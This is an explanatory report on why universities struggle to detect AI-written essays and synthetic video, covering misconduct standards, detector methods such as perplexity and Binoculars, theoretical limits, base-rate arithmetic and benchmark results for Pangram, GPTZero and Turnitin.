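# Why detecting AI-generated text is hard for universities, and how it compares with detecting synthetic video

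## What universities need to know and what a detector reports

AI text detectors are programs that estimate, from wording alone, whether a large language model produced a text. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, write by predicting one word after another. Researchers were building detectors by 2019, before ChatGPT existed. One from that year, GLTR, highlights predictable words. Dozens of standalone detectors are now available, according to CELT, the teaching centre of the University of Kentucky, and other companies have added detection to existing software. A related field works on synthetic video, which is video that AI has wholly or partly generated, including real footage with an altered face, lips or voice. Universities face the problem of detecting AI text whenever students write unsupervised, and of detecting synthetic video whenever students record a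 presentation or appear on camera.

The difficulty is partly technical, but it also arises because a university has to decide whether a student broke a rule, and a detector only measures properties of a text.

### What a misconduct panel has to decide

Many universities judge misconduct on the balance of probabilities, which means a panel can find against a student if the evidence makes it more likely than not that the student broke the assessment's rules. The University of Alberta's *Proving Academic Misconduct* contrasts this with the standard in criminal courts, which need proof beyond a reasonable doubt but can also compel witnesses and imprison offenders. A university has weaker powers to gather evidence and can only change the student's standing at the university. Some institutions apply the test before a case opens. Algoma University's *Understanding the Balance of Probabilities*,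 for example, tells lecturers to use it when deciding whether to file a notice of offence.

The OIA, which reviews student complaints in England and Wales, says in its *Casework note* on AI that the institution must prove what it alleges and the student need not disprove it. In one complaint in the OIA's *Case Summaries*, a university had found a student guilty of both colluding with an outside tutor and misusing AI. The OIA accepted the collusion finding because the tutor's help went beyond what the proof-reading policy allowed. But it upheld the complaint in part, since the university had not shown what evidence led its panel to conclude that the student had used AI to an extent that amounted to misconduct.

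The words "to an extent" matter because almost every student now uses AI in some way. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports a December 2025 poll of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank. In the poll, 95% used AI for something and 94% used it to help with assessed work, up from 89% a year earlier and just over half the year before that. For assessed work, 61% had asked an AI model to explain a concept, 49% had used one to summarise an article, and 25% had included AI-generated text after editing it. Only 12% had put AI-generated text directly into their work, up from 8% in 2025 and 3% in 2024. Students reported their own use, so the 12% figure may well be too low.

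A flawless detector of "AI use" would therefore flag nearly everyone, which would be of very little use to a panel. Even the 12% is not a count of rule-breakers, since some assessments now encourage or require AI. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (Ansari, 2026) coded 55 policy documents, mostly from universities and weighted towards the UK. Only 4 prohibit AI by default, 24 permit it within limits, and 14 leave the decision to teaching staff. Of the 55, 31 name categories of permitted use. Because the rules vary, the same AI-written paragraph can be misconduct in one module and allowed in another.

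The boundaries inside such schemes are also hard to enforce. *Heads we win, tails you lose* (Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2026) discusses a widely known scale on which one level allows AI for brainstorming but not drafting, and the next allows AI-assisted drafting if the student engages critically with the output. A student who asks AI for structured notes and lightly revises them into an essay could fall under either level. Most policies also don't say when an assessment begins. AI-assisted background reading might count as a breach if the assessment begins when the student receives the question, but not if it covers only the production of the final text. Analysing the finished wording cannot settle such disputes.

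### A source to inspect, or only a score

Universities have long used plagiarism checkers, which compare a submission with a store of existing texts and display the overlap. The panel can open the source, compare the two passages, and see whether the student cited it. As the University of Oxford's *The question of AI detection* explains, an AI detector has no existing document to compare against. It makes a statistical guess from patterns in the language.

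Turnitin, whose software many universities use, sells both a similarity check and an AI check, and their scores are easy to confuse. Turnitin's *Using the AI Writing Report* tells instructors that the two scores are independent. The AI report gives an overall percentage and highlights the passages behind it. A score of 60% means that the software attributed 60% of the qualifying prose to AI, including AI text later paraphrased by another tool, not that there is a 60% chance the student cheated. For results from 1% to 19%, the report shows an asterisk instead of a number because Turnitin's own testing found more false alarms in that range. The software needs at least 300 words of continuous prose and is unreliable on poetry, code and bullet points. Turnitin warns that the result should not be the sole basis for action against a student.

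An instructor has no independent way to check a paragraph that a detector has highlighted. Bassett and colleagues contrast this with spam filters and medical tests, which also deal in probabilities but whose results people can often confirm by other means. There is usually no way to establish afterwards how an unsupervised essay was written, so they conclude that a detector score can never show that misconduct is more likely than not, whether alone or combined with signs such as suspicious phrasing, a change in style or missing drafts.

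That goes too far, because several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they are independent of one another, and panels in other kinds of case reach findings without knowing how common the offence is. The argument is stronger when it questions whether the evidence is independent. A lecturer who sees a flag and then looks for words such as "delve" relies on much the same cues as the software, and will tend to notice whatever fits the suspicion. A conversation about the essay's content is a different sort of evidence, and Bassett and colleagues themselves accept that being unable to discuss their own work can count strongly against a student.

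The OIA takes roughly this approach, asking providers to understand the strengths and limits of detection software and to weigh its output against notes, drafts, file metadata, earlier assignments and, where useful, an oral examination. The University of Adelaide's *Determining The Outcome* similarly asks its investigators to judge each item's probative value, meaning how far they can rely on it to show that a breach is more likely than not. The probative value of a detector report depends first on how often the software is wrong.

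### Error rates, thresholds and AUROC

A detector can make two kinds of mistake. Suppose a university tests a detector on 100 essays of known origin, 20 written by an AI model and 80 by students working alone.

| | Flagged as AI | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Student-written | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

The false positive rate is the share of human essays that the detector wrongly flags, here 4 out of 80, or 5%. The false negative rate is the share of AI essays that it misses, here 2 out of 20, or 10%. The chance that a flagged student is innocent differs from both rates. In this example it is about 18%, because 4 of the 22 flagged essays are human. It also depends on the base rate, the share of all essays that are AI-generated.

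A detector gives each text a score and flags it if the score is above a threshold, usually one the vendor chose. A higher threshold wrongly flags fewer students but misses more AI text. The choice of threshold can look arbitrary for scores near it. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, a paper from August 2026, sorts the scores of a detector called EditLens into three zones: human below 0.16, AI-edited from 0.16 to 0.63, and AI-generated above 0.63. Essays scoring 0.62 and 0.64 get different labels even though their scores are nearly identical.

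Researchers often summarise a detector's performance without fixing a threshold by using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the detector scores a random AI-generated text above a random human one. Suppose three AI essays score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three human essays score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The AI essay scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of an AI essay and a human one, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

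A detector can have a high AUROC and still be unsuitable for a misconduct panel, because AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, including ones that would flag a third of innocent students. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, found that AUROC is often unrelated to how much AI text a detector catches when the false positive rate must stay below 1%. They argue for setting a very low false positive rate first and then measuring the share of AI text the detector still catches. They use a rate of 0.01%, or one human text in 10,000. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, compare detectors at 1%, and *SnapJudge* (2026), a paper on mathematics-heavy scientific writing, uses 0.1%. A detector that catches 90% of AI text at one of these rates may catch far less at a stricter one, so universities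 need the false positive rate to interpret a detection rate.

### How a text detector arrives at its score

The oldest approach still in wide use measures how predictable the words are. The detector feeds the essay to a language model and records, at each position, the probability that the model gave to the word that actually comes next. Perplexity condenses those probabilities into one number. For a text of L words with probabilities p₁ to p_L:

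perplexity = exp( −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) / L )

Take four words with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, and the formula comes to the fourth root of 64, about 2.8. On average the text was as hard to predict as a free choice among 2.8 equally likely words. If the probabilities are 0.1, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.05, the product is 1/40,000 and the perplexity about 14.1. Each word was a fifth as likely as before, so the perplexity is five times as high. (Real systems work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and on hundreds of them at a time.)

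Language models are trained to predict likely continuations, so their output tends to have low perplexity, while people's writing tends to be more surprising. A detector of this type treats low perplexity as a sign of AI. The method takes little computation and is easy to explain. It often works well on older generators, according to *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2026), but a user can disturb the pattern by changing the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words. The obvious weakness for universities is that the detector may mistake a student's plain, predictable writing for AI output.

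Hans and colleagues describe another weakness, which they call the capybara problem. If someone asks a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, the reply will contain word combinations that hardly ever occur. A detector without access to the request rates these combinations as improbable and classifies the text as human. In their example, GPT-4 wrote a passage with a perplexity well above the average for both human and machine text.

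Their detector, Binoculars, deals with this by comparing two closely related language models. It first computes the log-perplexity of the text under one model, which is the logarithm of the quantity above. Then it estimates how much surprise to expect from a machine in the same place. At every position it takes the whole range of next words that one model considers possible, weights each by its probability, and averages how surprising those words are to the other model. Hans and colleagues call the result cross-perplexity. The score is a ratio:

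Binoculars score = log-perplexity ÷ log-cross-perplexity

An unusual topic raises both the numerator and the denominator, so its effect largely cancels out. The score then mainly reflects how surprising the writer's word choices were compared with a machine's in the same context. Human text averages around 1, and the detector labels anything below 0.901 as machine-made. The capybara passage scored 0.73, so the detector correctly labeled it machine-made.

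The US Constitution scored 0.76, also on the machine side. Language models have seen it so often in training that they can predict it almost word for word. Three of the eleven famous texts that Hans and colleagues tried fell below the threshold. They do not treat this as a malfunction, because the score reflects how likely a similar language model would be to produce the text, and a model could produce the Constitution. A measure of what a machine could have written is awkward for a misconduct panel, which needs to know what a particular student did.

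Classifiers, the third family, learn from labelled examples rather than relying on an explicit theory of surprise. Developers collect texts whose origin they know, label them human or AI, and train a neural network to distinguish the two. One well-documented example is Pangram, a commercial detector. Emi and Spero, who work for the company, started with about 28 million human documents, all from 2021 or earlier so that they were unlikely to include AI text. For human documents in the training set, they had a language model write "mirrors", texts with closely matching content, so that the network could not distinguish human from AI text by subject matter alone.

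Most of these pairs were too easy, and the network soon stopped learning from them. So the developers ran the partly trained classifier on the large pool of human writing, made mirrors of the documents it wrongly flagged, and trained it again on this harder set. This technique, called hard negative mining, is meant to reduce false positives. The report describes the 2024 product; by October 2026, *SnapJudge* was testing Pangram 4.

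Classifiers work best on texts that resemble their training data. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, describe a detector as an instrument that is supposed to measure "machine authorship", which nobody can observe directly. A good result on a test collection shows that the detector can separate the human texts from the AI texts in that collection. If the human texts are longer, or come from novels while the AI texts do not, the detector may have learned to recognize length or genre instead of authorship.

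### What a student could submit on video

Video also raises the question of authorship, along with others. In Stephenson and Armstrong's survey, 22% of students had used AI to generate images, video or audio for any purpose, and 13% had used it to make visual aids, audio or other media for assessed work. Neither figure counts video separately, and an AI-made illustration in a slide deck is very different from a deepfake, which is synthetic video or audio that imitates a real person.

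In a face swap, software lays one person's face over another person's moving head. Everything else in the recording may be genuine, and the person on camera may have known the material and answered well. The university needs to find out whether that person was the enrolled student. If not, this is impersonation, an old offence that doesn't depend on the quality of the answers.

A video can show the real student with an altered voice, or with lips reshaped to fit replacement sound. The panel then has to decide whether the student said these words, in this language and in this way. The rules of the assessment matter as much here as they do for essays. Automatic dubbing might be acceptable in a history presentation, where the marks are for the argument, but it would defeat the purpose of an oral examination in French.

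If the presenter in a video is fully generated, the student may not have performed at all. The student supplies a script and perhaps a photograph, and the software generates a video of a person delivering the script. The script may be entirely the student's own work. Whether the submission breaks a rule depends on whether the student was being marked on content or delivery, and on what the student declared.

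A student can also film themselves reading an AI-written script aloud. Video detectors look for traces of generation in picture, movement and sound, and that recording contains none.

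## The mathematics of telling human from machine text

Text detectors work only if AI models and people write differently. If a model produced every possible essay exactly as often as students do, the wording would carry no information about its origin, and no detector could do better than guess. In practice, human and AI writing partly overlap, and the amount of overlap limits how well any current or future detector can work.

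### A ceiling on every detector

Total variation distance, or TV, measures how far apart two sources of text are. For example, essays on some topic might fall into three styles. Students write 50% of theirs in a plain style, 30% in a mixed style and 20% in an ornate one. For an AI model, the shares are 70%, 20% and 10%. The differences are 20, 10 and 10 percentage points, and TV is half their sum, which is 20 points, or 0.2. A TV of 0 means the two sources are identical. A TV of 1 means no text from one source could have come from the other. The full definition compares the probabilities of every possible text instead of three styles, but the calculation is the same.

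TV is also the largest gap that any flagging rule can open between AI essays and human ones. In the example, a detector that flags every plain essay catches 70% of the AI essays and wrongly flags 50% of the students' essays, a gap of 20 points. If it flags mixed essays as well, it catches 90% but wrongly flags 80%. No other rule does better than 20 points. So for any detector at any threshold:

detection rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

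Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this inequality into a limit on AUROC. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. Since the detection rate can never exceed the false positive rate by more than TV, the best conceivable curve starts at a height of TV, climbs at 45 degrees and goes flat when it reaches 1. The only area it misses is a triangle in the top left corner with two sides of length 1 − TV. Subtracting that triangle from the whole square gives:

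AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For a TV of 0.1, the AUROC ceiling is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, not much better than guessing. For a TV of 0.5, it is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875, but a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human essays can still catch at most 51% of AI ones. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that catching 90% at the same false positive rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) expresses the same limit as an error rate. If half of the texts are AI-generated, even an ideal detector that knows exactly how likely each source is to produce each text will misclassify (1 − TV)/2 of them. At a TV of 0.89, that is 5.5% of texts. Better engineering can bring a real detector closer to this error rate but not below it.

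### Whether AI text is converging on human text

The theorem holds for any value of TV, so it leaves open how well detection can work on today's models. Sadasivan and colleagues were pessimistic because they also assumed that more advanced models write text closer to human text. To test this assumption, they created an artificial language of three-token sequences, for which they could compute TV exactly, and found that larger neural networks imitated it more closely. In another experiment, they compared human web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model. There are too many possible texts to count directly, so they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared sequences of group labels. The estimated TV fell as the models grew.

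This is fairly weak evidence about current chatbots. GPT-2 was trained only to continue text, while chatbots are then trained further. The five-group method also discards most of the information in a text. Grouping can hide a difference between two sources but can't create one, so the method estimates a minimum for TV. The true TV could stay the same or even rise while that minimum falls.

*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) treats matching human text as the goal of training, and predicts that detection will stop working once models get close enough. But experiments with newer models suggest that post-training, the stage that teaches a text-predicting model to follow instructions and answer in a helpful style, can make its text easier to detect. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared models before and after this stage by having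 both versions continue the same human-written openings. The post-trained versions wrote text that was less like human text, and nearly all the detectors flagged it more often. In *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025), a detector was 97.33% accurate on text from a base model (one without post-training) and made no errors on text from some of the post-trained versions.

If a detector achieves a given AUROC, the ceiling formula implies that TV is at least 1 − √(2(1 − AUROC)). *SurfacePrint* (2026) tested detection from typographic features alone on five families of models. The average AUROC was 0.771 for base models and 0.917 for the versions trained to follow instructions. These scores imply an average TV of at least 0.32 for the base models and 0.59 for the instruction-trained versions. A student can remove this evidence by stripping out the formatting, so TV depends on the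 prompt and later editing as well as on the model.

Garland (2026) explains in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* that a classifier's performance supports inferences in only one direction. A classifier that separates two sources well proves that the total variation distance (TV) between them is large. But a classifier may fail because it is a poor one, so its failure doesn't prove that AI text has become undetectable. The pessimistic argument therefore holds only if someone gets a model to imitate a group of writers closely enough, in which case no detector that sees only the text can reliably tell the model's text from theirs.

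### Many students, many ways of writing

The analysis so far has treated human writing as a single source. Garland objects that a university marks work by many people with different writing habits, and that a detector usually has no information about how a particular student writes. Each student then has their own false positive rate, and the inequality applies to each student separately.

Suppose a student's writing has a total variation distance (TV) of only 0.05 from the AI model's. If the university requires that no student face a false positive rate above 1%, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI essays. A detector that catches 80% of AI essays must wrongly flag at least 75% of this student's own essays. If one student in ten writes like this, that detector's average false positive rate across the university is at least 7.5%, even if it never flags anyone else by mistake.

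Garland chose these numbers as an illustration, and nobody has measured how many students write so much like a model. Some data suggest that the example is too pessimistic for at least one population. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran the commercial detector GPTZero on applications to an American master's programme in public policy. It gave its high-confidence "AI" label to 0.8% of applicants from before ChatGPT. If GPTZero catches 80% of AI essays at that setting, at most about 1% of these applicants can have written as much like AI as Garland's example supposes. But applicants to a competitive programme may not resemble a first-year class. Garland also expects students and models to write more alike in a 500-word summary of a set article than in a personal reflection.

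### Longer texts and more of them

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that detection can still be possible when the total variation distance (TV) for one piece of text is small, because a detector can often examine many pieces. Suppose a phrase appears in 55% of AI sentences and 45% of human ones. TV for a single sentence is then 0.1, and the best guess about its origin is right 55% of the time. A detector that checks whether the phrase appears in more than half of the sentences is right about 84% of the time with 101 independent sentences and about 98% of the time with 401.

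The total variation distance (TV) between two collections of independent samples approaches 1 as the collections grow, provided that the sources differ at all. The number of samples needed for a given AUROC grows roughly as 1/TV², so halving TV means about four times as many samples are needed. Chakraborty and colleagues are thinking of cases such as a social media account, where an investigator can collect hundreds of posts. They also trained a simple classifier on news and encyclopedia passages, and its AUROC rose from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a second independent passage would raise the AUROC from 0.73 to only about 0.81, so something besides the extra evidence probably contributed.

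The two theorems are compatible because one concerns a single observation and the other concerns how evidence accumulates. The dispute is about which situation a university is in. In a later version of their paper, Sadasivan and colleagues replied that sentences in one document are correlated and that a lecturer can't realistically ask a student for many essays on one assignment. For example, a student who adopts a formal tone in the first paragraph will probably keep it up, so later formal sentences add little new evidence.

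Chakraborty and colleagues had partly anticipated this and extended their theorem to dependent sentences. They assumed that each sentence is partly predictable from the average of those before it. Under that assumption, detection remains possible but requires more text as the dependence grows stronger. The extension still requires all the text to come from one source, so it doesn't apply if a student writes the introduction and generates the rest.

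The differences between students that Garland points out are a bigger problem here. A student might use the telltale phrase in 55% of sentences, as often as the AI model does. A detector that compares this student with the average person will wrongly flag a 401-sentence portfolio about 98% of the time. Collecting more work makes the wrong answer look more certain, unless the detector also has examples that the student is known to have written alone.

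Schnell suggests collecting a different kind of evidence instead of more of the same. An examiner who questions a student can use each answer to choose a next question that someone who understands the essay would answer differently from someone who doesn't. In doing so, the examiner chooses an experiment with a larger total variation distance (TV). A watermark, a hidden signal that a generator adds to its output, also increases TV by making AI text more distinctive.

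### What a flag means when cheating is common or rare

Even when TV is large and the error rates are low, a panel needs one more number to interpret a flag. Take 1,000 essays, of which 100 are AI-written, and a detector with an 80% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate. It rightly flags 80 of the AI essays and wrongly flags 9 of the 900 human ones, so 80 of its 89 flags are right. This share, about 90%, is the positive predictive value. It changes with the base rate:

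| AI-written essays per 1,000 | False positive rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 80 | 9 | 90% |
| 10 | 1% | 8 | 9.9 | 45% |
| 100 | 4% | 80 | 36 | 69% |
| 10 | 4% | 8 | 39.6 | 17% |

The detector in the first two rows is the same, but a flag from it is strong evidence in one class and slightly worse than a coin toss in the other. Writing b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false positive rate:

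positive predictive value = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

The 1% and 4% false positive rates in the table are realistic. According to *Reimagining pharmacology education*, Turnitin claimed a rate of 1% when it launched its detector and later said the rate could be up to four times higher in some cases.

The formula also gives the base rate above which a flagged essay is more likely than not to be AI-written. With 80% detection and 1% false positives, that base rate is about 1.2%. With 4% false positives, it is about 4.8%. A flag from a good detector can therefore make AI authorship more likely than not in a class where AI writing is fairly common. But a panel seldom knows the class's base rate, and the class average may be a poor guide to a particular student.

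In one of the few direct estimates, Isley and colleagues found that 56% of applicants in the 2025 admissions cycle submitted at least one essay that GPTZero classified as mainly AI-generated, although the programme prohibited AI. If the detector's earlier false positive rate of 0.8% still held, fewer than 2% of the flagged applicants would have been flagged by mistake. On a task for which hardly anyone used AI, a much larger share of the same detector's flags would be mistakes. The same arithmetic applies to detecting fake faces in admissions interviews.

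The meaning of a "98% AI" score also depends on the base rate. Suppose the developer adjusted the scores on a collection that was half human and half AI, so that 98% of the texts with this score were AI-generated. In a class where only 1% of essays are AI-written, an essay with the same score has about a 33% chance of being AI-written. Schnell adds that the displayed number may not be a probability at all, and Turnitin's percentage is not one.

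### Checking many essays with several detectors

A university that scans all coursework tests each student many times. Suppose a student who never uses AI submits 40 essays during a degree, and each has a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged as AI-written. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. At 4% per essay, it is about 80%.

However, a student's essays share a style, so the errors are unlikely to be independent. Among 1,000 honest students with 40 essays each, a 1% false positive rate produces about 400 false flags. If the errors fall at random, they affect about 330 students, most of them once. At the opposite extreme, the detector flags every essay by the same 10 students and nobody else's. Fewer students face an accusation, but each has 40 flags, which a panel could easily mistake for overwhelming proof.

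Some lecturers try to protect students by using more than one detector, and *Gotcha GPT* advises professors to use as many as possible, along with a second human specialist. Whether this helps depends on how they combine the results. Suppose three independent detectors each catch 80% of AI essays and wrongly flag 1% of human ones. A lecturer who acts on any single flag will catch 99% of AI essays but wrongly flag about 3% of human ones. Requiring all three to agree reduces the wrong flags to one human essay in a million, but catches only 51% of AI essays.

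*Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) found a similar trade-off with real detectors for AI-generated images. When a flag from any one of three detectors was enough, the false positive rate was 20.7%. Requiring two to agree reduced it to 1.7%, and requiring all three to agree reduced it to zero. But in a smaller test, the two most dissimilar detectors agreed on only 7.5% of the AI images.

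The one-in-a-million figure is much too optimistic if detectors make the same mistakes. Of the 89 flagged essays in the table's first row, 80 were written by AI and 9 by humans. If a second detector's errors are independent of the first's, it will flag 64 of those AI essays and almost none of the human ones, so an essay flagged by both is AI-written more than 99.8% of the time. But if the second detector relies on similar cues, it might flag 90% of the AI essays and half of the human ones. An essay flagged by both would then be AI-written about 94% of the time, only slightly better than the first detector's 90% alone.

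Evidence on how far detectors share their errors is mixed. Schnell recounts a 2023 test by Weixin Liang and colleagues, who ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, all written without AI. On average the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated. All seven flagged the same 18 essays, whereas independent errors would have produced about three such essays at most. Those 18 had significantly lower perplexity than the rest. A plain style that misleads one detector can evidently mislead others that rely on predictable wording.

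*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested Binoculars, a perplexity method, and an open version of Pangram, a trained classifier, on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022. Both detectors flagged 5,278 of the pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. This is encouraging for anyone who pairs the two kinds of detector, but web pages may be a poor stand-in for student essays. Pangram's false flags clustered within websites, which suggests that page templates triggered many of them, and essays have no such templates.

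These detectors tended to miss the same AI texts, and the overlap was even greater between two Pangram products. Pangram 4, the company's commercial detector, missed 36% of the AI texts that the open version missed, but only 4% of those it caught. So when both products clear an essay, the second result adds less reassurance than it seems to.

Checking a text with a second detector also adds little if that detector is unreliable. *Style as a Confound* (2026) ran several detectors on the same academic papers from before ChatGPT and found false positive rates ranging from under 1% to nearly 100%. One method, based on how highly a language model ranks each word, flagged every paper, so it would agree whenever another detector flagged one.

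## Tests of text detectors on writing of known origin

To measure a detector's error rates, researchers need texts whose authorship is certain. For human-written texts, they use writing from before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Hardly anyone wrote essays with AI before then, so a flag on one of these texts is almost certainly a false positive. For AI-written texts, they have language models write new ones. Researchers still have to choose the old texts, the models and the prompts, and depending on those choices, the share of AI texts that one well-known detector missed ranges from zero to 80%.

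### Early tests

In one of the first independent comparisons, *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text*, Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues (2023) tested 14 tools, and none reached 80% accuracy. According to Plagiarism Today's *Additional Challenges to Detecting AI Writing* (2023), Turnitin came first. GPTZero wrongly flagged 3 human texts and missed 4 of 18 AI-generated texts, along with 12 of another 18 that combined AI generation with later edits. Another tool, Content at Scale, caught no AI text.

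With samples this small, a single text can change a rate by more than five percentage points. Accuracy, the share of all texts that a tool labels correctly, is also a poor guide for a university because it combines missed AI texts with false accusations and depends on how many texts of each kind the tester included. A program that labels every text human is 50% accurate on an even mix, and 95% accurate if only one text in twenty comes from AI.

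*Detecting LLM-Generated Text in Computing Education*, also from 2023, is one of the few tests on work that students had handed in. CopyLeaks was the most accurate detector, at 97.06%. Another detector, AI Text Classifier, labelled all the human-written Spanish submissions as AI-generated when the researchers applied a fixed threshold. In a few cases, cutting off the end of a submission was enough to cause a false positive.

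Developers were meanwhile advertising much better figures. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *RAID* that many developers claimed an accuracy of 99% or more, but that few had tested their detectors on shared data, and that the shared data were too easy. They built a public benchmark, RAID, whose human texts include research abstracts, Wikipedia pages, Reddit posts and news articles. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 of these human texts and on new texts from three recent AI models, and neither detector made a mistake.

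A perfect score on 200 texts is limited evidence of a detector's accuracy, because a detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of human texts has about a 5% chance of making no errors on 200 of them. As a rule of thumb, after no errors on n independent texts, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/n. RAID has also been public since 2024, so developers may have used it to improve their products.

### Commercial detectors on everyday prose

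In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas used a bigger collection and reported the two kinds of error separately. They gathered 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from old novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumé passages and 100 restaurant reviews. Four AI models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote a counterpart of similar length for every passage. Jabarian and Imas then ran three commercial detectors and a free one, a version of the RoBERTa language model that OpenAI had trained to recognise the output of GPT-2.

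Each detector gives a score between 0 and 1. The first two columns of figures below use a threshold of 0.5, and the ranges cover the four AI models.

| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed | AI passages missed if at most 0.5% of human passages may be flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0.1–0.35% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 100% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% | 0.8–23.0% |
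| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% | over 99% |

RoBERTa missed few AI passages at the 0.5 threshold only because it flagged nearly everything.

The last column applies what Jabarian and Imas call a policy cap. They first fix a limit on false positives, then set each detector's threshold to meet it. With a cap of 0.5%, or one human text in 200, only Pangram caught nearly all of the AI text. It missed less than it had at a threshold of 0.5. It had flagged no human texts at that threshold, so the cap allowed a lower one.

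GPTZero's 100% miss rate results from exceeding the cap on false positives by about five passages. It wrongly flagged about 14 of the 1,992 human passages, and the cap allows 9. A higher threshold would normally clear some of them, but the number stayed the same at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, which suggests that these passages had scores at or near the maximum. If so, GPTZero could stay within the cap only by flagging nothing. With a cap of 1%, it missed between 0.2% and 2.9% of the AI passages.

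The results probably overstate the accuracy of all the commercial products a little. Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds using the same passages they used to count errors, whereas a university has to fix its threshold before the essays arrive. Half of their human passages come from novels published before 2000, some of which contain no full stops. Chatbots don't write like that, and few students do. The collection is also too small to test very strict limits. Jabarian and Imas tried a cap of 0.01%, but a single passage out of 1,992 is 0.05%.

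### Scientific papers and imitated styles

Researchers at the University of Florida judged detectors much more harshly. Layton, Traynor and colleagues took about 6,000 papers submitted to leading computer security conferences before ChatGPT, had AI models write a version of each, and ran five popular commercial detectors on both sets. False positive rates ranged from 0.05% to 68.6% and false negative rates from 0.3% to 99.6%. The researchers call the tools "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts." The university's *Watching the detectors* (2026) summarises their paper, *AI Wrote My Paper and All I Got Was This False Negative*, written for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

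Detectors at the two ends of such a range would perform very differently on a batch of 1,000 essays, 100 of them AI-written. With a false positive rate of 68.6%, a detector would wrongly flag about 617 of the 900 human essays, so even if it caught every AI essay, no more than 14% of its flags would be right. With a rate of 0.05%, it would wrongly flag about one human essay in every two batches. Two of the five products performed well, according to the university, so the extremes are a poor guide to any particular product, but they show that a university that chose badly could wrongly flag most human essays.

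However, the detectors became far less reliable when the AI versions used more complex vocabulary. The university describes the drop as dramatic but gives no figure.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested how another change in wording affected the detector versions available in June 2026. It collected 495 human passages of about 500 words by 99 established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all from before 2022. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 297 passages from a plain request of a few words, and another 297 on the same topics imitating a particular author's style.

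| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Plain AI passages missed | Imitations missed | Imitations of scientists missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 (10%) | 25 of 99 (25%) |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 (11%) | 24 of 99 (24%) |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 (4%) | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 (18%) | 29 of 99 (29%) |

Imitating someone else's style lowered Pangram's detection rate from 100% to 90%, GPTZero's from 99% to 89%, and Originality.ai's from almost 100% to 82%. In science, all three rates fell to between 71% and 76%. This fits the evidence that post-training gives chatbots a recognisable default style, which is easy to detect but less apparent when they imitate someone else.

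Epoch AI does not explain why science was hardest. One plausible reason is that the strict conventions of scientific writing leave less room for human and machine text to differ. Fiction leaves more room, and Pangram missed only 1 of 99 fiction imitations. The figures for individual models are rough because the samples are small. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 science passages by Gemini, or 48%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 32% to 65%.

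Even so, the detectors caught most imitations. A student who tried this with a 500-word piece would have had roughly a nine in ten chance of being flagged by Pangram or GPTZero. The detectors are much less effective against software made to defeat them.

GPTZero made more errors on abstracts, which are shorter than the passages in Epoch AI's test. For *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues collected 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the 306 from 2013 to 2015. The researchers also gave an AI model the body of each article and had it write a new abstract. Pangram missed just under 3% of these, and GPTZero about 15%.

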